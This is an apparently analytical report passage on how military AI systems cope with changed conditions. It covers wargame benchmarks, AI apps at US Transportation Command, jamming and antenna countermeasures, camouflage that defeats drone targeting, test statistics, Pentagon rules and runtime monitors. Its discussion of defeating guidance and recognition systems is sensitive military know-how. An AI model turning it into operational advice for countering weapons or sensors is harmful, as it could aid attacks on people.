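Wargame benchmarks come closer to testing a plan against an enemy, although they differ a lot in how much the enemy can do.

*WGSR-Bench* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses questions from a Chinese wargaming platform with more than 400,000 recorded battles. One part tests whether a model understands the situation on the map, through multiple-choice questions about terrain, positions and relative strength. People averaged 79.9 points and the best model, Doubao-v1, averaged 58.2. The gap was widest on questions requiring an overall judgement of a complex situation, where people scored 85.9 and no model scored above 37.5. Making that judgement is roughly the step Boyd called orientation. But the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed, and the battles were recordings, so no enemy reacted to an answer.

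COA-Bench allows the enemy only one reply. In *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 artificial scenarios and gave one side, Blue, a fixed plan in each. Blue won 92% of the battles when the other side, Red, answered with a single random plan, and 82% when Red drew eight plans and used the best. A tool tested against a single enemy reply could therefore look better than it is.

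Red's choice is cruder than it sounds, however. The benchmark scores every plan as

quality = 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk

and Red picks its highest-scoring plan. The formula has no term for how well that plan counters Blue's, so Red is choosing a good plan in general. The raider from the previous section, who goes wherever the convoy is weakest, would be a harder opponent.

Vidra and colleagues also tried a group of programs that proposed five plans for Blue, tested them against Red's replies and revised the best two before the battle. Blue again won 82% of the time, although Red now drew only four replies to each plan. The revisions made little measurable difference to the pressure from Red. All the planners in these tests picked plans partly at random and none was a language model, so the results are about how to test plans rather than what current AI can do.

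They had intended part of the scenario description to influence the plans, but the program stored it and never used it. They found this mistake because changing the description did not change the results at all. Any headquarters could check its own tool the same way, by changing an important fact, such as the state of a bridge, and seeing whether the plan changes.

*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests attack plans against an enemy that responds throughout the battle. In a two-dimensional simulator, bombers and fighters attack a command centre behind layers of air defence. A language model trained on earlier simulated battles runs the defence, predicting where the aircraft will go and directing its fire to meet them. The attackers follow their written plan to the end, because Huang and colleagues wanted to measure the quality of the plan alone.

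The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded with plans from four general language models. The simple enemy is the version without the predictive model.

| Plans written by | Easier setting: simple enemy | Easier setting: predicting enemy | Harder setting: simple enemy | Harder setting: predicting enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 48.0 | 54.7 | 50.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3 | 44.0 | 65.3 | 53.3 |
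| GLM-5 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 6.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 |

The predicting enemy was never easier to beat than the simple one, but the differences are modest. Each percentage matches a whole number of battles out of 75. If there were 75, Gemini's plans in the easier setting won 44 against the simple enemy and 36 against the predicting one, a difference that could be due to chance. Averaged over the table, the share of attacks that failed rose from 66.2% to 71.5%, a relative increase of about 8%. The paper's summary gives 31.8%, perhaps from a different set of plans.

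Huang and colleagues' planner uses several agents to propose routes, estimate losses, coordinate the aircraft and check for rule violations. Its plans succeeded 61% of the time against the predicting enemy, compared with 49% for Gemini, the next best. The paper's headline improvement of 19.4% over a single language model comes from a separate test against the simple enemy, in which the planner succeeded 86% of the time and the single model 72%.

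Adapting can also make an enemy's defence worse. In another test, Huang and colleagues gave the defence a predictive model that treated all aircraft as equally important. One attack plan's success rate rose from 62% against the simple enemy to 90%, possibly because decoys drew the defenders' attention. It fell to 53% when the researchers retrained the model to give more weight to the bombers. Predicting with the wrong priorities was worse for the defence than not predicting at all, which supports Boyd's emphasis on orientation over speed.

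A headquarters could use a simulated enemy like this to find weak plans before an operation. The simulation would show which plans work unchanged against an enemy that reacts, but not how well the staff or their software would adapt them.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

Unlike the staff experiments, ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games by acting, without instructions. SAIL-ON's agents had the related task of coping with changes to a game they already played.

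Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark have risen quickly. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best frontier model scored 0.5% at the benchmark's release in March, on games that people could solve. In July, the foundation measured Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. Its September report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives GPT-6 Astra 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% on another harness with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view.

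These results make it risky to conclude from tests with GPT-4 or the models of 2025 that language models cannot handle new situations. The two September scores came from the same model, so the surrounding software made much of the difference between them. A military staff tool built on a strong model could therefore still adapt poorly if it lost track of earlier reports.

Working out the rules of a game is still easier than fighting an opponent who changes them. The games don't include an opponent who studies the player for weaknesses, as the attackers did in Go. The player can learn by trying things, and loses only points for a wrong guess. A better model also wouldn't remove the main limit of COA-GPT's 2024 test, in which the program gave its orders once and couldn't revise them.

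### In the Iran war

Armed forces used AI tools in staff work during 2026, but public reports describe little use of them for planning. Park and colleagues, two of whom work for South Korean defence bodies, write that secrecy is why there are few public evaluations of systems that automate the whole process. They also cite reports that Anthropic's Claude model, used within the US military's Maven Smart System, has helped analyse intelligence and rank potential targets.

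The most detailed account comes from US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the other commands. When the war with Iran began in February 2026, the command moved its data specialists from another building onto the operations floor. In *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026), the command's chief data and AI officer, Ryan Samuelson, said the specialists built about 33 tools in the first two weeks, aiming for a working version of each within 24 hours.

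One tool picked out incoming State Department cables that affected the command's work, such as those announcing new restrictions on bases or overflight. Another took about 15 seconds to summarise the past day's movements for the commander, including how many had been late. Samuelson said this used to take four or five hours of staff time. Both tools mainly helped people notice when events departed from the plan, which is valuable, but people still had to decide what to do about a closed base or a late aircraft.

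In a case from early in the war, AI tools came closer to changing a plan. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* relays a July report that the command used AI agents to assess airfields after Spain blocked access. The agents helped staff look for alternatives when an assumption about where aircraft could land had failed. The relayed report doesn't compare the results with what the staff would have found without the agents, or how quickly.

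Samuelson is the only source for nearly all of this. The Vanguard USA found no second source for the number of tools and notes that nobody has independently confirmed the time savings. Wider access to chatbots adds little evidence either way. Oliverio (2026) reports in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* that a military version of ChatGPT opened in August for controlled unclassified information, which excludes classified war plans.

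If Samuelson's account is right, people did much of the adapting at Transportation Command. Operators brought problems to the specialists beside them, who wrote new software to solve them, tried it and changed it after complaints. About half of the 33 tools were still in use by the autumn.

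## How have AI-enabled weapons and sensors fared when field conditions changed?

AI-enabled weapons and sensors have often lost much of their accuracy when field conditions changed. Where they recovered, people had usually collected new data and altered the software or hardware. Onboard guidance has helped drones hit targets despite jamming, but pilots and makers still report trouble with camouflage, moving vehicles and bad weather. Most of the figures come from armies at war or companies with products to sell, so they indicate the direction of a change more reliably than its size.

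Transportation Command's specialists could fix an app with its users beside them, but a weapon's developers are usually far from the front, and an enemy is trying to undo their work.

### A new angle, then snow

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described a US Air Force test of an experimental target recognition program (reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*). The program had worked well on data from a sensor that looked for one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence estimate was 90%.

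Simpson blamed the training data. He didn't say how many images there were, and the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so we can't tell which change caused the drop. It still resembles what happened to robot-arm models when someone moved the camera. It is harder to fix, though, because filming Russian or Chinese missiles from every side is more difficult than filming more pedestrians for a driverless car. Some developers generate artificial images from the few real ones.

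Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video, had the same problem on a larger scale. Much of its early footage came from the Middle East. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about the programme, told The Wire China that its accuracy fell to 30% or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine, the algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow. They also couldn't distinguish an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, which made them useless for assessing damage. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%, and began to rise after the Americans collected satellite images of the Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and had the vendors retrain the software.

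Manson doesn't say how far the scores rose. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven identified fewer than 30% correctly. Neither account defines accuracy. A commander would want to know which errors the software makes, because software that misses half the tanks and software that labels tractors as tanks could both score 50%.

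Unlike in those cases, US Marines deliberately tried to fool the software in a test of a detector from Squad X, which DARPA (2019) describes as a programme to make AI a true partner for infantry squads. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the test from a book by Paul Scharre, who writes about military AI. For six days, Marines walked about in front of the detector to provide training data. On the seventh, eight of them tried to touch it without setting it off, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a fir tree in front of him.

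The test was informal, but it shows how easily people can find a weakness. The Marines did it in a day without access to the software, whereas the program that beat KataGo trained for millions of games.

These are old systems, and Scharre himself said that the Marines' result did not indicate what AI could do by 2023. Later reports describe better but mixed results. CSIS's March 2025 think-tank study, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, says that the range at which Ukrainian drones recognise targets has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in ideal conditions. It also says the software can counter decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye.

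Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, was less positive a year later. He told Air Force Times' sister paper that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets, "because they are all still camouflaged". He sells such drones, so he has little reason to understate what they can do. Both accounts could be right, since software can detect targets from further away than before and still miss most of what an enemy has hidden.

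In 2023, the Americans began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels. Manson reports that the software can now recognise a Chinese destroyer, at least in a demonstration, but is still less accurate than anyone would want. On a boat with a single camera, one drop of spray on the lens can interrupt the tracking.

### From 55% to 6%

The best-documented decline in weapon performance in Ukraine is that of satellite-guided munitions. These contain little or no AI in the current sense, but they depend on the assumption that they will receive a genuine satellite signal. The enemy can make that assumption false by jamming, which drowns the signal in radio noise, or by spoofing, which replaces it with a false one.

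The Excalibur, an American 155 mm artillery shell, uses GPS to steer towards coordinates that crews enter before firing. According to a confidential Ukrainian report on nearly 3,000 of these shells, cited by Kyiv Post, the hit rate fell from 55% in January 2023 to 6% in August. The Washington Post, which first revealed the assessments, gives a similar fall, from more than 50% to less than 10%. According to The New York Times (2024), two artillery commanders said Ukraine had stopped using the shells.

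The 6% figure is rough because crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and nobody saw where many of them landed. If, for example, observers saw only 50 shells land in August and three of them hit, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 17%. Even 17% is far below 55%, so the decline is hard to dismiss if the observed shells were typical.

The cost figures in the same report don't quite match the success rates. The cost of a successful strike rose about sixfold, from $300,000 to $1.9 million, but a fall in the success rate from 55% to 6% should have raised it about ninefold. The two sets of figures may cover different periods or define success differently.

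The report blamed jamming, and the timing supports this, though other causes probably contributed. Guided shells from other countries, including some that don't use GPS, also became less accurate, and nobody could explain why. Excalibur takes a long time to program, and Kyiv Post suggests that hurried crews may have skipped steps or entered the wrong height for the target.

JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a guided one, is a clearer case. It surprised the Russians in February 2023, but within weeks its hit rate fell, and bombs missed by 65 feet to three-quarters of a mile. The Americans delivered more resistant guidance systems in May. The Russians stepped up their countermeasures over the summer. The hit rate was lowest in July, but it was above 60% for much of the year.

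Losing the GPS signal alone should not make a JDAM miss by three-quarters of a mile. According to the US Air Force, half of all JDAMs should land within 30 metres of the target without GPS, on flights of up to 100 seconds, if the aircraft gives the bomb an accurate starting position. The bombs that missed badly were either following false signals or had an inaccurate starting position, and it is unclear whether Ukraine's Soviet-designed jets could provide an accurate one.

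A weapon that works well when launched one way can fail when launched another. Nearly 90% of GBU-39 small bombs hit their targets when Ukrainian aircraft dropped them, but the ground-launched version, which a rocket carries into the air, proved ineffective. The Pentagon's chief buyer said that an adapted weapon, which experts took to be this one, had failed because of jamming and other tactical and logistical problems. Reuters' *US long-range bombs headed to Ukraine as ATACMS supply dwindles* (2025) reports that an upgraded version was ready by March 2025. According to Ukrinform's *U.S. to resume shipments of long-range bombs to Ukraine*, the upgrade included stronger connections inside the weapon, which suggests that some of the failures were mechanical.

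The 90% figure covers five or six months at most, because the aircraft version arrived in November 2023 and the assessments ended in April 2024. Ukrainian officials expected the weapons that were working then to become less effective within a year.

### Eight channels, then twenty-four

Ukraine also jams Russian weapons, particularly glide bombs, which are ordinary bombs with wings and a guidance kit. Russia has responded mainly with an antenna that compares the signals reaching each of its several elements and filters out interference. In theory, an antenna with n elements can cancel interference from up to n − 1 directions, so eight well-placed jammers can defeat an eight-element antenna.

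In early 2024, Russian engineers fitted glide bombs with eight-channel antennas, according to Trench Art's *To Deflect Russia's 'Miracle' Glide-Bombs, a Ukrainian Team Invented a New Jammer*. Night Watch, the Ukrainian team behind a jammer called Lima, responded with what its leader called "eight-fold jamming coverage". Better antennas arrived in early 2025 and made earlier versions of Lima ineffective. Night Watch's leader says in *Ukraine’s latest defense against Russian missiles* that his engineers took three months to build a version that could defeat the new antennas.

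By then the antennas were changing again. Militarnyi's *Russia Begins Equipping Aerial Bombs with 12-Channel Kometa Antennas* shows a 12-element antenna from the remains of a glide bomb in April 2025, and in July Khomenko described one with 24 elements. If the simple rule held, defenders would need three times as many jammers against the 24-element antenna as against the eight-element one.

Russia also made the bombs fly further. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine learned how to jam Russian bombs* (2025) points out that this keeps the aircraft away from air defences and might help against jamming. But a bomb that loses the satellite signal continues on inertial guidance, which estimates the bomb's position from its movements. UNITED24 Media notes that this guidance becomes less accurate with time and distance.

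Claims of success in this contest go out of date quickly. Charter 97 (2025) wrote that Russian industry had not yet overcome Ukraine's jamming, but that same year Night Watch was struggling with the new antennas. The general claim that jamming works has better support. *Countering Russia's Glide Bomb Warfare in Ukraine*, from the NATO-affiliated JAPCC, rates electronic warfare as the most effective countermeasure to glide bombs. But neither side has published hit rates that would show how much each new antenna or jammer achieved.

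### The last kilometre

Jamming is an even bigger problem for small attack drones, because a pilot flies them by radio while watching video from the drone. If the link fails just before impact, the drone usually misses.

One solution is a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone and carries the video and commands. Radio noise doesn't affect it, so defenders need physical means such as nets and guns. But the cable adds weight, can snag, and limits the drone's range. Russia used fibre-optic drones along with glide bombs and long-range strike drones against Ukrainian supply routes, and the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, judged that the campaign had probably helped Russian forces advance near Pokrovsk. Because Russia combined the weapons, it's unclear how much the fibre-optic drones contributed. American planners don't expect to be able to use fibre-optic drones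 in a war over Taiwan, where they would have to cross open sea.

The other solution is onboard terminal guidance. The pilot usually picks a target on the screen and software steers the drone for the final 100 to 1,000 metres, so the attack can continue if the link fails (Euromaidan Press, *We try anything that can kill more Russians*). Ukraine built such systems by retraining publicly available AI models on its own combat data. Breaking Defense (2025) quotes the CSIS study's estimate that these systems raised the success rate from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

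The study describes this as a three- or four-fold improvement. The ranges would allow anything from 3.5 times to eight times, so the smaller claim is safer. Such a gain could come from removing the need for a working link. As a hypothetical example, suppose a good pilot hits 75% of the time with a working link, but the link lasts to the end of only 20% of attacks. The pilot then succeeds 15% of the time, while software that steers as well as the pilot without needing the link succeeds 75% of the time. Without jamming, the software would not improve that pilot's results, though it could still help a beginner.

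Short-range drones began to get terminal guidance on a large scale in 2025, and longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026, according to Trench Art. In France 24's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, an analyst says that one of the newer types, the Hornet, can select its own target without a connection. Of 13 strike videos that Ukrainian units had posted, nine were from more than 80 km behind the front. The videos are good evidence of the drone's reach but reveal little about its success rate, since units choose which ones to post.

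Makers' claims have a similar weakness. *Ukranian Drones* cites a manufacturer's pamphlet that credits the semi-autonomous Bumblebee with more than 1,000 combat flights, a count of flights, not hits. The EurAsian Times reports that a Russian company, Kaysant, told the news agency TASS that its drone locks on at 500 metres and keeps pursuing if jamming cuts the link. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns that many details of military AI are secret, and that journalists often seem to repeat the marketing of Palantir, which builds Maven's current software, without further scrutiny.

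People who use or build the drones also report failures, and these reports deserve more weight because they go against the speakers' interests. A Ukrainian pilot, Bohdan, told Euromaidan Press that the targeting system his unit had tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" and worked badly on moving targets, such as a vehicle on rough ground. Developers told The Gaze that weather, visibility and electromagnetic interference change how guidance software behaves.

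In DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025), the drone maker Azhnyuk says that full autonomy is feasible in one-off demonstrations but that mass deployment is "nowhere in sight". Interceptor drones still depended on skilled pilots then. In the year since, drones such as the Hornet have taken over more of the target selection.

In June 2026, Russian vehicles appeared with bold zebra stripes, painted on to defeat the software. Todd Humphreys, quoted in UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), said that the stripes make a vehicle look unlike the images in the training data. This is an adversarial shift, like the Marines'. Humphreys expected any one pattern to work only briefly, until developers retrained the software on thousands of images of striped vehicles. His explanation is plausible, but he gave no figures for how many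 attacks the paint had prevented.

The paint should most affect drones that find their own targets. When a pilot marks the target, the software only has to follow that patch of the image. It doesn't have to recognize a truck, and bold stripes may even make the patch easier to follow. Giving a drone more independence from its pilot therefore protects it against jamming but exposes it to tricks that wouldn't fool a person.

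### Who does the adapting?

Some of these weapons adapt in flight. A glide bomb switches to inertial guidance when it loses the satellite signal, and a drone changes course as its target moves. The British Storm Shadow missile has two navigation systems besides GPS, one of which compares the ground below with a stored map, so jamming affects it less. Designers built in each of these responses beforehand, as with the drone controller that adjusts to wind. None of the public accounts describes a weapon learning to recognise striped trucks during an attack. Organisations had to learn how to handle changes that the designers had not allowed for.

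That process starts when someone notices a failure. A battalion commander near Bakhmut noticed one when he flew a reconnaissance drone through fog and watched each rocket from a HIMARS launcher miss. Many Excalibur shells landed unseen, so no one could tell whether they had missed. People also have to be willing to report what they see. Ryan's *Adaptation for a New Geopolitical Era* cites a 2022 report that the Russian army usually replaced or punished anyone it thought had failed, which gave officers a strong reason to keep quiet.

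Next, engineers have to find the cause. Ukrainian forces removed equipment from modified Russian drones, and Night Watch analysed the new antenna mathematically and worked out new positions for its jammers. For recognition software, engineers collect images of whatever it fails to recognise and have people label them. Maven's early managers found years of old video in cupboards but couldn't use it. Military volunteers labelled the newer footage inconsistently and sometimes wrote expletives on it. One American agency now has a $700 million contract just for labelling.

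Retraining can be the quickest part of adapting an AI system to new conditions. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes how the American targeting cell for Ukraine called Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms and had them retrained overnight. But Manson told The Wire China that the recovery "took time". Both accounts can be true if each round of training took a night but the team needed many rounds, with new images for each.

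The improved software then has to be installed on the weapons, and an attempt to put Maven's algorithms on American drones failed at this step. Vendors delivered late, the software was hard to fit to many types of drone, and some companies preferred to use their own algorithms. In March 2026 Manson said that automatic target recognition on these drones had not been successful.

The published times vary a lot.

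| System | What went wrong | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven in Ukraine | Snow and unfamiliar tanks | Retraining on new satellite images | Overnight for a round of training; longer for the recovery |
| JDAM | Jamming, within weeks of February 2023 | More resistant guidance in May 2023 | Two to three months |
| Lima jammer | New Russian antennas in early 2025 | New version of the jammer | Three months |
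| Ground-launched small bomb | Ineffective by May 2024 | Upgrade ready by March 2025 | At least ten months |

Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, said that radios in Ukraine last about three months before someone has to reprogram or replace them. He said a new weapon is at its peak for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. That is probably too short to be a general rule, because Excalibur's effectiveness declined over several months. Ryan, a retired Australian general, quotes a range of one week to about three months for the whole innovation cycle.

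Even so, Patt's figures show why the speed of the response matters. Suppose a weapon hits 55% of the time for two weeks, then 6% of the time until an update restores its accuracy, and the cycle repeats. If the update takes twelve weeks, the weapon hits 13% of the time on average. If it takes two weeks, the average is about 30%. A weapon that hit 70% of the time when new but still took twelve weeks to update would average only 15%.

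Ryan proposes attacking the enemy's learning directly, for example by deceiving him about what works or interfering with how his units share lessons. A striped truck slows the enemy's learning a little if it makes him spend weeks collecting and labelling pictures of stripes. An army could also show a false pattern for a while and change it when the retrained drones arrive, as the raider did to the convoy that learned from his last move.

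The process can also fail without enemy action, when nobody passes on a change that someone already knows about. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, an American missile hit a school in Minab. It killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school had once been inside a naval compound, but satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2016. Sources who had heard the preliminary findings told CNN that the military had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence.

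Members of Congress asked whether Maven had selected the school, but they had received no official explanation when Air Force Times reported on the strike in March. Former officials blamed people rather than AI. A later Los Angeles Times investigation, as relayed by The Decoder, described ageing target databases and a missed note that identified the building as a school. If that is right, better image recognition or faster retraining would not have corrected the record, though an automatic comparison with public maps might have prompted someone to check it.

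## How can people tell when a system has met conditions it cannot handle, and what should it do then?

Testing before a mission can show which conditions a system cannot handle, but only among the kinds of conditions people test. During the mission, people can detect a problem only if it affects something the system measures. Software monitors can catch many unfamiliar situations, but most of their alarms may be false, so a system needs a response that does little harm when there is no real problem. Often this can be a fallback, a simpler behaviour that engineers have already checked.

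Ukrainian crews learned only after firing Excalibur shells that they had stopped working. An army would rather find out before firing, or at least while a weapon can still turn back.

### Three hundred clean runs

Suppose testers send the convoy's driving software on 300 trips and it never fails. If the true chance of failure on each trip is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. With p at 1%, that is

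0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

Software that fails on 1% of trips or more would therefore pass this test less than 5% of the time, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. They can estimate this upper limit by dividing three by the number of trips without a failure, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trips.

A fleet could still have ten failures in 1,000 trips without contradicting the test. Good software can also often fail the test. A program that fails on only 0.5% of trips has just a 22% chance of completing 300 trips without a failure.

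This arithmetic assumes that the test trips are independent and resemble the later ones. If only 30 of the 300 took place at night, the clean record supports an upper limit of only about 10% on the failure rate at night. If none took place in snow, it sets no limit for snow. Suppose 5% of wartime trips involve conditions the testers left out, and the software fails on all of those. The overall failure rate could be nearly 6%, even though the 1% limit was correct for the conditions they tested.

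The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Three hundred trips without a failure are evidence of reliability. To learn about robustness, testers have to create difficult conditions deliberately, for instance by introducing changes hidden from the system's designers, as in SAIL-ON, or by using opponents trained to find its weaknesses. Such tests can expose faults, but they can't show how likely the system is to fail in the next war, because nobody knows how often each kind of surprise will occur.

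### After the update

A test result applies only to the software version tested. If developers update the software every two weeks, repeating all 300 trips for each version means more than 21 trips a day. Testing many versions also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Suppose a company submits twenty versions, each of which fails on 1% of trips. There is about a 63% chance that at least one will complete all 300 trips without a failure, and the company would naturally field that one.

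Old test results keep some value when engineers know exactly what has changed. HYDRA could alter only five parts of its model, so testers could try its planner with many of the permitted values before a campaign. The drone that adapted to wind changed only a set of weights, and its designers could limit those weights and test the extremes. A retrained recognition network is harder to test, because retraining can change its answer for any image. Running it on stored images would show whether it had lost the ability to recognise something in them, but not whether retraining had introduced a new weakness.

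The same presidential memorandum directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system their people depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This should prevent a supplier from invalidating test results with an undisclosed change, but an enemy can still invalidate them by changing its methods.

### What the rules require

The United States has had a directive on autonomy in weapons since 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, calls for testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon also has to finish an engagement within time and area limits that match the commander's intentions.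 If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from its operator.

Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. A modified version needs another review if its algorithm, targets, place of use, likely enemy countermeasures or other features differ so much that the original approval no longer covers it. The armed services must also monitor for changes in the design or the surroundings that call for more testing.

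Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected, don't need the senior review. Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that some weapons are in this group only because of a rule about how people use them, so the same hardware could become an autonomous weapon if the rule changed. The directive also leaves out software that isn't part of a weapon. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that this is a serious gap, because tools that recommend targets or rank courses of action also shape decisions to kill.

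The Pentagon's testing offices have added more detailed guidance for AI. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental tests, which help engineers find faults while they are still building a system. In September 2025, the department also issued a guidebook for autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025). Its *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) gives procedures for operational tests, which come later and examine whether a system does its job in realistic use. Under the directive, the director of operational testing also sets standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service.

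Practice seems to be looser. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, published answers from officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for all 300, and some were at an early stage, when not knowing is more forgivable. But if no one monitors a system after deployment, its test results can go out of date unnoticed.

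The rules are also changing. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered that the weapons directive be updated within 90 days. On 24 July, Tan described the update as still pending, and no published version has turned up since, though one may exist. A Senate bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

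Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth pushed for speed in a September 2026 order on defences against drones, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and approvers must grant interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay. That is reasonable, since a base under attack tonight may be better off with an interceptor that fails one time in ten than with none. But it is difficult to decide what counts as a material change, because an unchanged interceptor may have to stop different drones from those it was reviewed against.

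For autonomous systems more widely, two officials wrote on 19 October that the Pentagon would use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which ones to buy in quantity (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*). Combat provides realistic conditions, but the failures it exposes have already done their damage, and the records can be poor, as they were for Excalibur. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the task force for operational testing will also handle training and deployment, which may make it awkward for the task force to report that a system isn't ready.

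### Watching while it runs

A runtime monitor is a program that checks during a mission whether the main system is still in conditions it can handle. Engineers look for signs other than the system's own confidence rating. That rating would be the simplest to check, but it can be high when the system is wrong, as it was with the Air Force's missile detector.

One warning sign is disagreement between models. Engineers train several networks for the same job, each with a different random start. The networks tend to agree on inputs like their training data, because they all learned the same answers from it, and to give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. But because they share training data, they can also make the same mistake. If every truck in the training pictures had plain paint, all the networks may agree that a striped truck is something else.

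Another sign is distance from the training data. A monitor can record the usual value and spread of each measurement and compute

distance² = sum of ((measurement − usual value) ÷ usual spread)²

Suppose a truck's wheels normally slip by 5%, give or take 2, and its engine runs at 90 degrees, give or take 4. If slip rises to 11% and the temperature to 94, they are 3 and 1 times their usual variation away from normal. The combined distance is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, which is unusual enough to deserve a check. For images, engineers often use a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it, because it rebuilds strange scenes less accurately than familiar ones. Both methods measure how unusual an input is, not how dangerous it is, so they can flag a harmless pink tractor and miss a false satellite signal that looks ordinary.

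The third sign is a failed prediction. HYDRA checked for this after each battle, but a monitor can also do so during a mission. For example, a guided bomb can compare the position from its inertial guidance with the satellite fix. If the two suddenly differ by half a mile, the bomb should treat the satellite fix as unreliable. This check can catch problems whatever their cause, but only after they begin to affect the task. An enemy could also avoid detection by shifting a false satellite signal a few metres at a time, keeping each difference below the alarm threshold.

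Combining these signs helps because each one misses something. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, monitored robots that had learned household-style handling tasks from demonstrations. A fast statistical test checked for erratic movement, where the robot's plans contradicted those it had made a moment earlier. A slower vision-language model checked for robots that moved smoothly and confidently without getting the task done. Together they detected 18% more failures than either did alone. Both checked for failure rather than novelty. Failure is probably the better target, because an aircraft or truck that copes with a strange situation doesn't need rescuing.

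### Three alarms in four

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when real novelty is rare. Suppose one mission in 50 meets conditions the system can't handle. The monitor detects 95% of these and also raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary missions. In 1,000 missions there would be

20 × 0.95 = 19 real alarms

980 × 0.05 = 49 false alarms

Only 19 of the 68 alarms, or about 28%, are real. A crew that has turned back three times because of false alarms will be tempted to switch the monitor off.

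The absence of an alarm from the same monitor is much more informative. Of the 932 missions without an alarm, only one meets conditions the system can't handle. The monitor is therefore quite good at confirming normal conditions, provided its 95% detection rate holds for whatever the enemy does next. That rate has to be measured on known examples of novelty, so the limits of testing apply to the monitor as well.

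If the system had a second monitor with the same error rates and responded only when both raised an alarm, 88% of those joint alarms would be real. The pair would detect only about 90% of the novel missions, though. The calculation also assumes that the monitors make their mistakes independently, which they will not do if both use images from the same muddy lens.

The 5% also applies to a whole mission. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 72,000 checks in two hours. If the checks were independent, each would need a false-alarm rate below one in a million to keep the total at 5%. Designers usually require a problem to persist for some time before the alarm sounds. This reduces false alarms but uses up time the system may need to respond.

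### A simpler driver underneath

Engineers have long paired an advanced controller that they can't fully verify with a simpler one that they can. A small switching program runs the advanced controller and switches to the simpler one when a monitor detects a problem. The engineers need to verify only the simpler controller and the switching program, so they can update the advanced controller more freely.

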